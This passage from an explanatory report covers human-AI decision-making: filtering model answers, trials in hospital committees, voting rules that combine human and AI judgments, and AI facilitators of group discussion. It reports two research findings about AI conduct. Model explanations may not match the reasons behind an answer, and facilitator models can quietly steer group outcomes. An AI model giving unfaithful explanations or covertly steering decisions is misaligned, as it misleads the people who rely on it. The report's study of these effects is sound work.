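If 60% of a model's statements are true (a = 0.6) and the user judges each statement correctly 90% of the time (b = 0.9), then out of every 100 statements the user will on average accept 54 of the 60 true ones and 4 of the 40 false ones. So 93% of the accepted statements are true. If b is 0.5, the user accepts 30 true statements and 20 false ones, which is still 60% true, so the user's judgment doesn't improve on the model's own rate. If b is 0.4, only half of the accepted statements are true, and the user would do better to believe everything.

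Filtering also makes the user reject more true statements as models improve. If the model is right 95% of the time and b is still 0.9, more than 99% of what the user accepts is true. But in every 100 statements, the user rejects on average 9.5 true ones to catch 4.5 false ones.

Iizuka doubts that the filters people use to catch falsehoods work well on chatbots. People learn these filters from how other people speak, and AI may not give the same signs. Users may also unconsciously treat a chatbot as a person and so apply the wrong filter. Later research mostly supports this worry. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people often overestimate how accurate a model's answers are, especially when the explanations are longer. They overestimated less when the wording of the explanation matched the model's confidence. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent language and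 citations can hide factual errors from people evaluating a model's answers.

Users may miss a model's corrections. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), English, German and Chinese speakers rated the accuracy of statements before and after reading a model's response. Most forms of pushback did not reliably convey that a statement was false. The study tested two possible reasons, that models object indirectly and that they mix objections with agreement.

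In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave secretly controlled whether a chatbot gave right or wrong answers to reasoning puzzles. According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, participants who consulted it followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong. These rates can replace b and 1 − b in the formula. If a model is right 60% of the time, about 64% of the answers these users accepted would be true, only four points more than if they had accepted every answer.

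People can get better at filtering out wrong advice. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in another of the experiments, participants rejected 42% of the wrong advice, up from 20%, when they earned a small bonus for correct answers and saw at once whether they were right. If they still accepted right answers at the old rate, the 64% would rise to about 71%. A pharmacist judging answers about drugs may do better than people solving unfamiliar puzzles, but her hospital would have to measure this.

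### Asking for an explanation

People can filter a model's answers by asking for its reasons, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the answer. The pharmacist should therefore treat the model's explanation as an argument to check. If the model says that the rash began before the first dose and the patient's notes confirm this, she has a good reason to doubt that the antibiotic caused it, whether or not the model used that fact to reach its answer.

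She can also test whether the date affected the model's answer. In a copy of the notes, she moves the start of the rash to two days after the first dose and asks again in a new conversation. If the model still rules out the antibiotic and its other reasons do not justify this, its explanation is probably incomplete. She should repeat both versions a few times, since a model's answer can vary even when the notes stay the same.

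### A trial on the team's own cases

Published tests rarely match a particular team's work, so the medicines committee should run its own trial before relying on a model.

1. **Sample real cases.** Draw about 100 past cases at random, choosing only from those where the right answer is now known, and remove the answer from the notes. Add some rare or difficult cases and score them separately. If a model gets 90 of 100 cases right, its true accuracy on such cases is probably between 83% and 94%. If it gets 18 of 20 right, the range is 70% to 97%.
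2. **Record human answers first.** Staff write down their answers and how confident they are before they see the model's. Otherwise nobody will know what they would have said without it.
3. **Ask the model.** Give it the same information, in the wording that staff will use in practice, and record its answer and confidence.
4. **Score both.** Someone who does not know which answers came from the model grades them all and counts dangerous errors separately. Even if the model makes none in 100 cases, its true rate could be as high as 3%. The committee then makes a calibration table for the staff and another for the model, and counts the cases that only one of them got right.
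5. **Test the model under pressure.** In some of the cases, argue for a wrong answer, ask as a patient instead of a pharmacist, or change a fact that the model cited.
6. **Measure the filter.** Show staff the model's answers to cases they have not seen, and record how often they accept right ones and wrong ones.
7. **Repeat the trial when the model changes.** The committee should also repeat it after changing the model's instructions or the documents it can search. Reusing some of the old cases makes the results comparable. New cases guard against the possibility that the model has since learned the old ones.

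## Combining separate human and AI judgments

After its trial, the medicines committee knows roughly how often its staff and the model are right, and on which cases they differ. It still needs a rule for turning their answers into one decision. The pharmacist could read the model's answer before deciding. She and the model could also answer separately, and the committee could count their votes, perhaps giving more weight to the better source. Or the committee could use the model's answer alone. None of these rules involves discussion, so their accuracy depends mostly on a few numbers that a trial can measure.

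### How well people use an AI's advice

Most research has studied AI as an adviser. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The paper compared results across tests with different scales using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), which means very roughly that the average person with AI beat 74% of people without it. But the combination did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.23).

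The losses came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). On creative tasks, such as writing a text, the combination did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.19). This gain was based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work a person can supply the ideas while the AI fills in the routine parts.

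The result also depended on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people worked with an AI that was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. When classifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong.

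Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.35). Performance was better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this could reflect other features of those experiments.

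Only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a measurement of the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helped people, but not whether people improved on the AI's performance. Comparing a team with the better of the human and the AI is also a demanding test, because the team can only use the better source alone if it knows in advance which one that is. The committee knows which is better because it ran a trial.

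People may follow advice when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives examples of both. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. In a study by Dell'Acqua, recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and did worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Agarwal and colleagues found that people also discount correct advice.

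### Whether to answer before seeing the advice

One way to protect people's judgment is to have them answer first. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling et al., 2026) tested this with PULSE, a medical model that searches the scientific literature. On 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease, PULSE's first-choice diagnosis was right 57% of the time. Junior specialists working alone averaged 35%, residents 23%, and the one senior specialist scored 66%.

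Five junior specialists diagnosed each case, then saw PULSE's answer and could revise their own. Their final accuracy was between 48% and 56%, and none beat PULSE. Three other junior specialists and three residents saw its answer from the start. These specialists scored 45–60% and the residents 49–62%.

Surprisingly, the doctors who had answered first ended up closer to the AI. In 6–15% of their cases, only the doctor or only the AI was right, compared with 12–37% for the doctors who saw its answer from the start. With only eleven doctors, and different ones in each group, the study is weak evidence about which order is better. But if a team records people's answers before they see the AI's, it can still combine the two in some other way, which it can't do once everyone has seen the advice.

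### Letting a second person break ties

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared AI advice with a voting rule called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

The comparison used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous, a video was fake or an offender would be rearrested. The tree was more accurate than advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when the researchers pooled the data.

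The difference comes from how each method handles disagreement. People who disagreed with correct AI advice adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. Advice did better when the AI was wrong, because people rejected it 80% of the time, while tiebreakers sided against the AI only 47% of the time.

The tree was still more accurate than advice on average, because when the AI and the person disagreed, the AI was right more often than not. In every 100 cases, they disagreed in about 34, and the AI was right in 21 of those and wrong in 13. Tiebreakers would correctly decide about 15 of the 21 and 6 of the 13, or 21 in total. People taking advice would correctly decide about 7 and 10, or between 17 and 18 in total. By the same rough arithmetic, someone who always sided with the AI would also get 21 right, so the tree was probably no more accurate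 on average than the AI alone.

The tree also takes more human work, because a second person has to break ties. This happened in 20% of cases when expert doctors judged colonoscopy videos, and in 49% when people judged hotel reviews. Some of the tree's advantage may therefore come from the extra person, and a fairer test would also give the adviser method a second person for difficult cases. The researchers also simulated the tree by pairing up recorded answers, so they didn't observe how people behave when working in one. A doctor who knows that a colleague will settle any disagreement may look less carefully.

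Explaining the advice didn't remove the gap. Berger and colleagues looked at 16 versions of the tasks in which the AI explained its advice, and the tree was more accurate in 11. It was less accurate in three, all involving hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time and so made poor tiebreakers.

The tree's results depend on the tiebreaker's skill. When the tiebreaker was among the best third at the task, the tree beat advice by 17 points for the weakest third of first judges and by about 6 for the strongest third. When the tiebreaker was among the worst third, the tree did slightly worse than advice. A hospital could therefore let junior staff judge every case and use its senior pharmacist only for the disagreements.

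### When the tree beats the AI alone

Suppose that each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability m, on yes/no questions, and that their errors are independent. The tree gives the right answer if the first person and the AI are both right, or if just one of them is right and the tiebreaker is too. Its accuracy is therefore

hm + h(1 − m)h + (1 − h)mh.

There is a shorter way to compare this with the AI alone. The tree's answer differs from the AI's only when both people would vote against the AI. This helps when the AI is wrong and both people are right, which has probability h²(1 − m). It hurts when the AI is right and both people are wrong, which has probability (1 − h)²m. The tree beats the AI if the first number is larger, or in other words if

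(h / (1 − h))² > m / (1 − m).

The tree is right more often than the AI alone only if the square of a person's odds of being right exceeds the AI's odds. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, a person's odds are 7 to 3, or about 2.3. The square is 5.4, which exceeds the AI's odds of 4, and the tree is right 82.6% of the time. If people are right 60% of the time and the AI 90%, like the pharmacist and the model in the case of the rash, the square is 2.25 and the AI's odds are 9. The tree is then right 79.2% of the time, much more often than the pharmacist but less often than the model.

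The formula also shows that the tree beats a single person by h(1 − h)(2m − 1). This is positive whenever the AI is right more than half the time, so a hospital that insists on human approval of every decision has good reason to prefer the tree to a lone pharmacist. But as models improve, people must be more accurate for the tree to beat the AI alone. They must be right more than 75% of the time if the AI is right 90% of the time, and more than 91% if it is right 99% of the time.

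In practice the bar is higher, because people and AI tend to make mistakes on the same cases. If their errors were independent, tiebreakers would be equally accurate whether the AI was right or wrong, but they were right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% when it was wrong. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested the tree on six datasets about skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrest and world events. On all six, the tree was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by 2 to 10 points, but less accurate than the AI alone. It needed 28–44% fewer human judgments than the vote. In the rearrest data, the AI was only slightly more accurate than people, but people's answers overlapped more with the AI's than with one another's.

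The formula counts all errors equally, though missing a melanoma is usually worse than removing a harmless mole. If the AI gives a probability, the hospital can adjust the tree for this by having the AI vote "melanoma" whenever it puts the chance above, say, 20%. At the extreme, the AI always votes "melanoma", and a lesion is judged harmless only if both doctors say so.

### Giving better sources more weight

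The tree gives the AI and each person one vote, even if the AI is far more accurate. For independent votes on a yes/no question, the best weight for each voter is the logarithm of their odds of being right:

w = ln(p / (1 − p)).

This works because independent evidence multiplies the odds, and adding the logarithms of the odds is equivalent to multiplying the odds. A model that is right 90% of the time has a weight of ln 9, or 2.20, and a person who is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. If two such people disagree with the model, their combined weight is 1.69, so the committee should side with the model, but three have a combined weight of 2.54, so it should side with them. The condition for the tree is the special case in which two people together outweigh the AI.

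On yes/no questions, someone who is right half the time has a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong has a negative weight, because the opposite of their answer is usually right.

The table compares the rules for two pairs of accuracies, assuming independent errors. For advice, it assumes that people who disagree with the advice adopt it 34% of the time when it is right and reject it 80% of the time when it is wrong, as in the ten datasets.

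| Rule | People 70%, AI 80% | People 60%, AI 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| Majority of three people | 78.4% | 64.8% |
| One person with AI advice | 75.4% | 71.0% |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| Weighted vote of two people and the AI | 82.6% | 90.0% |
| AI alone | 80.0% | 90.0% |

When two people who are each right 60% of the time vote with an AI that is right 90% of the time, the weighted vote always gives the AI's answer, so their votes don't affect the result. More people can help slightly. If three people who are each right 70% of the time vote with the same AI, the weighted vote is right 91% of the time, and with five such people this rises to 92.5%.

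The main difficulty is knowing the weights. As before, 90 right answers in 100 trial cases are consistent with a true accuracy for the model of about 83% to 94%. At 83%, two pharmacists who are each right 70% of the time should outvote it, but at 94%, even three should not. The pharmacists' accuracy is uncertain too. The weights are correct only if errors are independent, so three pharmacists who trained together and make the same mistakes deserve less than three times the weight of one. Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority of better-than-chance voters is more likely to be right than a single voter, also assumes independent errors.

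### Pooling open-ended diagnoses

Doctors usually have to find a diagnosis among thousands, not answer yes or no. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) studies how to combine answers of this kind. It uses 2,133 short written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis, together with 40,762 answers from physicians. Five language models diagnosed the same cases: Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2.

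Each physician and model gave a ranked list of up to five diagnoses. Software matched different names for the same disease to a single code in a standard medical vocabulary. In each list, a diagnosis scored 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, multiplied by a weight based on the source's accuracy. Each model had its own weight, while all the physicians shared one, since many had diagnosed only a few cases. The pooled list contained the diagnoses with the highest total scores.

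Suppose a physician lists a drug reaction and then measles, and a model lists scarlet fever, a drug reaction and measles, in that order. With equal weights, the drug reaction gets 1½ points, scarlet fever 1 and measles 5/6. The drug reaction wins even though the model ranked it second. If the model had three times the physician's weight, scarlet fever would win by 3 points to 2½.

Groups that mixed physicians and models beat single physicians, single models, and groups of only physicians or only models. Adding a physician improved every model's results, even though four of the five models were better than the average physician. Even the worst model usually helped physicians a little, and either of the two best models helped more than another physician did.

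The table shows how often the right diagnosis was among the five listed. The last two rows, calculated from the study's figures for missed diagnoses, show how often at least one of the two lists contained it. The pooled list can't do better, because it draws only on those two lists.

| Source | Right diagnosis listed |
|---|---|
| One physician | 51% |
| One model | 46–66%, depending on the model |
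| Five physicians, pooled | 78% |
| One physician or one model | about 66–76% |
| Five pooled physicians or one model | about 82–85% |

Combining physicians and models improved group diagnoses because the two made different mistakes. When a model left out the right diagnosis, a single physician listed it 30–38% of the time. Models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when they were wrong. The vocabulary also lists more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong answers tend to differ from one another while right answers name the same diagnosis. On a yes/no question, by contrast, two wrong answers are always the same.

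Pooling also helps groups of models, though less. In *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy*, Barabucci, Shia and colleagues (2024) applied the same scoring, without the accuracy weights, to 200 cases. Four early models listed the right diagnosis 59% of the time on average. Their pooled answers included it 78% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-4, the best of the four.

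The result doesn't contradict the losses Vaccaro and colleagues found, because nobody in the study by Zöller and colleagues had to decide whether to believe the AI. The five models are now old, and current ones miss fewer diagnoses, so physicians have fewer mistakes to correct. The platform may also have favoured instructive cases over very common and very difficult ones. Zöller and colleagues think the improvement is probably an upper limit on what hospitals could expect.

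### When the AI is far ahead

Microsoft has tested a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO on much harder cases. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. The test used 304 cases and 21 American and British doctors (The Stack, *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*).

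If the AI was right 85% of the time, the physicians were right about 20% of the time. With such a large gap, human votes can add little to the AI's accuracy.

The yes/no formulas give absurd advice here. They give a negative weight to a physician who is right 20% of the time, so her vote counts against whatever diagnosis she names. But picking the right disease out of thousands 20% of the time takes a lot of skill, so her answer is good evidence for that diagnosis.

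The formulas leave out how often people who are wrong give the same wrong answer. Let s be the probability that two physicians who are both wrong name the same diagnosis. Suppose the hospital follows the AI unless two physicians separately name the same other diagnosis. If errors are otherwise independent, this rule gains h²(1 − m) in accuracy and loses (1 − h)²ms, compared with always following the AI. On a yes/no question s is 1, which gives the same condition as for the tree.

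With the AI at 85% accuracy and physicians at 20%, the rule gains about 0.6 right diagnoses in every 100 cases and loses 54 times s, where s is the chance that two physicians who are both wrong name the same disease. It therefore beats the AI alone only if s is below about 1%. On easier cases, where physicians might be right half the time and the AI 80% of the time, the limit would be 25%. A hospital could measure s in its own trial. On hard cases, s might well be above 1%, since a misleading symptom can lead two physicians to the same wrong diagnosis.

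Even if s were zero, the physicians would raise the AI's accuracy on the hard cases only from 85% to just under 86%. One physician would have to diagnose every case, and a second would have to diagnose the roughly 83% of cases in which the first disagreed with the AI. Each additional right answer would take about 300 physician diagnoses, which few hospitals could afford.

Physicians can add more to an AI's judgment if their mistakes are very different from the AI's. Huang and colleagues found that PULSE tended to choose complicated explanations. For example, it diagnosed a rarer and more severe form of inherited high cholesterol without enough evidence. It also leaned towards diagnosing cancer when a scan showed a mass. A doctor who knows about these tendencies can check for them, and could be useful even if she is much less accurate overall.

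Staff may also know something that the AI doesn't. For example, the nurse may have seen the rash fade when the patient stopped the antibiotic. If she only votes, the committee learns which answer she prefers but not what she saw. She would do better to tell the model and the pharmacist before either answers.

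## Bringing a model into a group's discussion

The nurse who saw the rash fade can tell the rest of the committee only if they talk. But groups often miss such facts even when they talk, because they spend much of the discussion on what everyone already knows.

### What groups leave unsaid

Psychologists study this problem with the *hidden profile*, a task that Garold Stasser and William Titus made famous in 1985. Experimenters divide the facts about several options among a group's members, so that the best option stands out only when the members combine what they know.

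Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked groups of three to choose one of three candidates for a professorship. The right choice was the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings on ten attributes, such as teaching and funding. Each member saw the same four attributes, plus two that nobody else saw. The table shows the number of exceptional ratings.

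| Ratings counted | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four that everyone sees | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All that member 1 sees | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| All that member 2 sees | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| All that member 3 sees | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All ten | 4 | 3 | 3 |

A group that discusses only the shared ratings will choose C. If the members vote without talking, each candidate gets one vote. Member 2 starts out preferring B and must hear about three of A's strengths, two from member 1 and one from member 3, to see that A is ahead.

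Part of the difficulty is that a fact is less likely to come up when fewer members know it. If each member independently has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all three know will come up 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), compared with 40% for a fact that only one knows. A's three hidden strengths will all come up only 6% of the time (0.4³).

People also make the problem worse. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) explain that group members tend to share facts that support the option they already prefer. Some say little because they are nervous or leave the work to others, and groups may settle on an early favourite before hearing everything.

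### A facilitator that does not know the answer

A facilitator can try to draw these facts out without offering an opinion. Alsobay and colleagues tested this with 281 groups of five, who chose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each member's own facts favoured Myloria, but the group's combined facts favoured Eldoron. Some groups had no help, some saw a reminder to share what they knew, and others had a facilitator. The facilitator was either an untrained sixth participant or GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which posted every 90 seconds in this experiment.

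| | No help | Reminder | Human facilitator | Model facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member contributed a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with the model mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help, but did not make better choices. The differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. In at least 40% of the groups with the model, members mentioned enough facts to favour Eldoron but still chose another city. Their choices followed the facts about Myloria more closely than the facts about Eldoron, perhaps because everyone initially preferred Myloria. The researcher Alan Dennis had noted in 1996 that giving a group information does not ensure that the group thinks about it.

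Córdova and colleagues got a better result with a facilitator that chose when to speak. Whenever someone posted a message, GPT-5 rated from 0 to 100 how useful each of three interventions would be:

- A summary scored highly if the group was discussing several attributes at once or someone asked what they had covered.
- A nudge scored highly if someone had contributed nothing specific or had gone quiet for eight to ten lines.
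- An objection scored highly if the members had agreed quickly without exploring alternatives. It made a case for a rival candidate.

An intervention scored lower if the facilitator had recently made one of the same kind. If the top score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message of fewer than 75 words. If a participant posted before the message was ready, the system discarded the draft and started again.

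The model had no access to the candidates' ratings unless someone mentioned them, so it could not simply name the right candidate. However, when it addressed the whole group, its instructions listed which attributes each member alone could see. This may have helped it direct questions, such as those about teaching, to the right member. A real committee rarely has such a list, though job titles are a rough substitute.

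The experiment had 138 three-person groups, 46 in each of three conditions. All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the groups without a facilitator (32.6%), 26 of the groups with a shared facilitator (56.5%), and 26 of the groups where each member had a private facilitator (56.5%).

The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 21–47% for groups without a facilitator and 42–70% for groups with each kind of facilitator. When the two kinds are combined, the gain is 24 percentage points, and a standard calculation gives a range of about 7 to 41. The facilitator probably helped, but the true gain could be modest or very large.

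A group succeeded only if its members were unanimous, and facilitation also made them much more likely to agree on someone. Some of the gain may therefore come from persuading the last holdout in groups where two members already preferred A. A committee that decides by majority might gain less. Nearly every facilitated group also received a summary, and most received an objection, so it is hard to tell which intervention mattered.

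The experiment had no human facilitator, so it cannot show whether the model was better than a good human one. The untrained human facilitators in the city experiment did not improve decisions, but trained ones might.

The hiring task may also have been easier, because one member of each group already preferred the right candidate, whereas nobody's facts in the city task favoured Eldoron. The hiring facilitator used a newer model, timed its messages better and objected to early agreement. Testing that facilitator on the city task would help show which of these differences explains the result.

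### A devil's advocate or a mediator

Sometimes a member knows something important but is afraid to disagree with senior colleagues. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) created 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". In one condition, a model acted as devil's advocate and questioned the majority's view after every eight messages. The juniors were more satisfied, and the atmosphere became more flexible. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a junior explained the appeal: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion."

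In another condition, the junior could also send the model an objection privately. The model reworded it and posted it as its own, so that nobody could tell its source. Juniors participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. Perhaps this is because nobody is obliged to answer a model's objection. The seniors could dismiss it as routine contrariness, and the junior could not defend it without risking being identified as its source.

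The study mainly measured how people experienced the discussion, so it does not show that a devil's advocate leads to better decisions. One junior in the earlier experiment thought it was better to save the effort if the outcome would be the same.

A mediator tries to find a position that people who disagree can accept. The best-known AI mediator is the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants wrote their opinions on a political question. One model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how strongly each participant would endorse them. Participants criticised the resulting statement, and the machine revised it.

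The experiments involved 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). More than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) notes that the first statements represented majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones tended to give minority views too much weight.

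Later work questioned the goal as well as the method. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. It also argues that participants must be able to trace and contest how a statement represents them, not just endorse it. A separate study of 1,850 Germans found that people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially those already sceptical of AI.

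*Habermolt* (2026) points out that a machine can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This saves time, but people who stay out of the discussion lose the chance to have it change their minds.

### A model that contributes ideas

Models can also contribute their own ideas. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), players tried to guess a hidden word, such as "compass". After each guess, they received a score for how close its meaning was to the target. Each player had ten guesses and passed the best one to the next player in a chain, for ten rounds. Some chains consisted only of people, some only of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some mixed the two at random.

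The mixed chains did best. Their best guess in each round scored 88 on average, compared with 65 for chains of Gemini alone. The hidden word itself would score about 202. Chains combining Gemini with GPT-5.1 scored 73, so some of the benefit comes from combining different kinds of player, but adding people helped more than adding a second model.

In 99% of rounds, Gemini on its own stayed close to the guess it inherited, even when that guess was poor. People jumped to new areas more often, which gave Gemini better starting points. Gemini scored much higher in mixed chains than on its own, while people scored about the same in mixed chains as in all-human ones. All-human chains caught up with the mixed ones by the last two rounds, so the advantage was mainly speed. The players didn't talk to each other, so the study is better evidence about taking turns on a problem than about meetings.

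Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested a more realistic case in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), a field experiment with professionals developing product ideas for their company. According to Córdova and colleagues' summary, individuals with AI performed about as well as teams, but teams with AI did not perform significantly better than teams without it. On this evidence, an AI teammate helps a person working alone more than it helps a team.

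### One shared assistant or one for each member

In the hiring experiment, groups with a shared facilitator and groups with private ones made the same number of correct decisions, though 46 groups per condition may have been too few to detect a real difference. The two setups affected the discussion differently. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 of the six private ratings for the right candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups with no facilitator. Groups with private facilitators revealed 1.9, an increase that could be due to chance, but their members repeated shared facts only about half as often as members of groups with no facilitator.

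Participants preferred the shared facilitator, rating it higher on all eight usability questions, significantly so on seven. One person with a private facilitator complained that it "had different responses for every group member". A shared facilitator is also easier for a committee to check, since everyone sees the same messages.

The case for sharing one assistant is stronger when assistants act for their users. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave simulated users either one shared agent or an agent each. In one test, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% if they could message each other and 7% if they could not. In larger teams, many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that did fell from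 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

Separate agents also failed to use information they already had. In a simulated clinic, each patient's agent tried to book an urgent appointment. For some patients, the facts showing that the case was urgent arrived over several calls. When Opus 5 failed to book one of these patients properly, some agent had all the facts by the end 80% of the time. The groups choosing a host city had much the same problem.

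In another test, agents placed a group order, such as a shared meal. The agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the relevant request, but often acted before reading it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases after blocking agents from checking out with unread messages. Opus 5 then got 73% of them right, compared with 46% in reruns without the block. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. Separate agents can therefore work well when someone designs rules for them.

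These agents represented users with competing wishes, and no real people took part. The members of a medicines committee want the same thing and can talk to each other directly, so they could reasonably use private assistants to prepare and a shared one in the meeting.

### Whether the facilitator steers the outcome

A facilitator decides what to repeat, whom to call on and when to object, any of which could affect what the group chooses. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in groups of three that divided real money, $7,200 in total, among charities. In the larger of two studies, 225 groups each held three five-minute discussions: one with no facilitator, one with a model that summarised, and one with a model that watched for problems such as premature agreement.

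Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, which was already high, but some charities received different amounts. The Global Fund for Women's average share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the facilitator that watched for problems, and 3.8 points lower with the one that summarised. In the transcripts, facilitators often seemed to repeat a participant's proposed split, which could make an unusual suggestion everyone's starting point. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so others should repeat it before relying on the exact figures.

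Participants did not seem to notice. They preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. Yet speaking turns were no more evenly divided, and people felt slightly less heard on average (4.4 out of 5, compared with 4.5). Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". The model in the city experiment did get more of the quiet members to contribute, so this outcome is not inevitable.

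Steering is easier to defend when there is a right answer. The hiring facilitator was meant to change what groups chose, and it improved their choices. Nobody can say, however, whether the Global Fund for Women should have received 5.5 points more. A human chair or whoever speaks first also steers a meeting. But a hospital could use the same model in hundreds of meetings, and a slight bias would then push all of them in the same direction.

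As a precaution, a committee can log the facilitator's instructions, the model version and every message, including any the system discarded. The instructions deserve particular attention. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examined a pro-life bias in the context that the chatbot Grok added to discussions. When the researchers removed one guideline from Grok's instructions, the bias was no longer statistically significant.

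The committee can also withhold members' preferences from the facilitator until everyone has shared their facts, and tell it not to repeat proposed figures. The committee can vary the order of the options and alternate between models from different developers. It can also replay old transcripts to the facilitator with the names of two drugs swapped. If the facilitator objects more often to whichever drug has a particular name, the name is influencing its objections.

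Such tests show what the facilitator writes, but its effect on people is much harder to measure. Suppose it raises the chance that a committee approves a drug from 50% to 55.5%. An 80% chance of detecting this would require about 1,300 decisions made with the facilitator and 1,300 made without it. No single committee meets that often, so hospitals would have to pool their records. Even a well-tested facilitator must leave things out of its summaries, and what it omits can favour one side even if it has no general bias.

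### An order for the meeting

For a decision such as which drug to recommend, the evidence supports roughly the following order. No experiment has tested the whole sequence.

1. **Write private judgments.** Before the meeting, members write down their recommendation, their confidence and their reasons, and mark any facts that others may not know. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, review evidence that once people see each other's opinions, the range of views narrows and collective error rises. A model can help members prepare by asking questions. In Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, seven minutes of this led to better discussions of public policy than written prompts did (by 0.27 standard deviations). The measure covered things like respect and justification, not whether anyone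 was right.
2. **Share facts before preferences.** The facilitator collects the facts in one list and asks quiet members what they would add. Private judgments are not enough without this step. Everyone in the hiring experiment made a private choice first, and two-thirds of the groups without a facilitator still failed.
3. **Compare every option against the whole list.** Groups in the city experiment often mentioned the right facts and then ignored them. Going through the options one by one makes it harder to judge only the early favourite.
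4. **Ask the model to argue for the runner-up.** It should do this once a favourite emerges, because groups can settle too early. It should speak only for itself, since juniors felt less safe when it passed off their objections as its own.
5. **Write a second private judgment.** Members can then disagree without having to do so in front of senior colleagues. Comparing the two sets of judgments also shows how the discussion changed people's minds.
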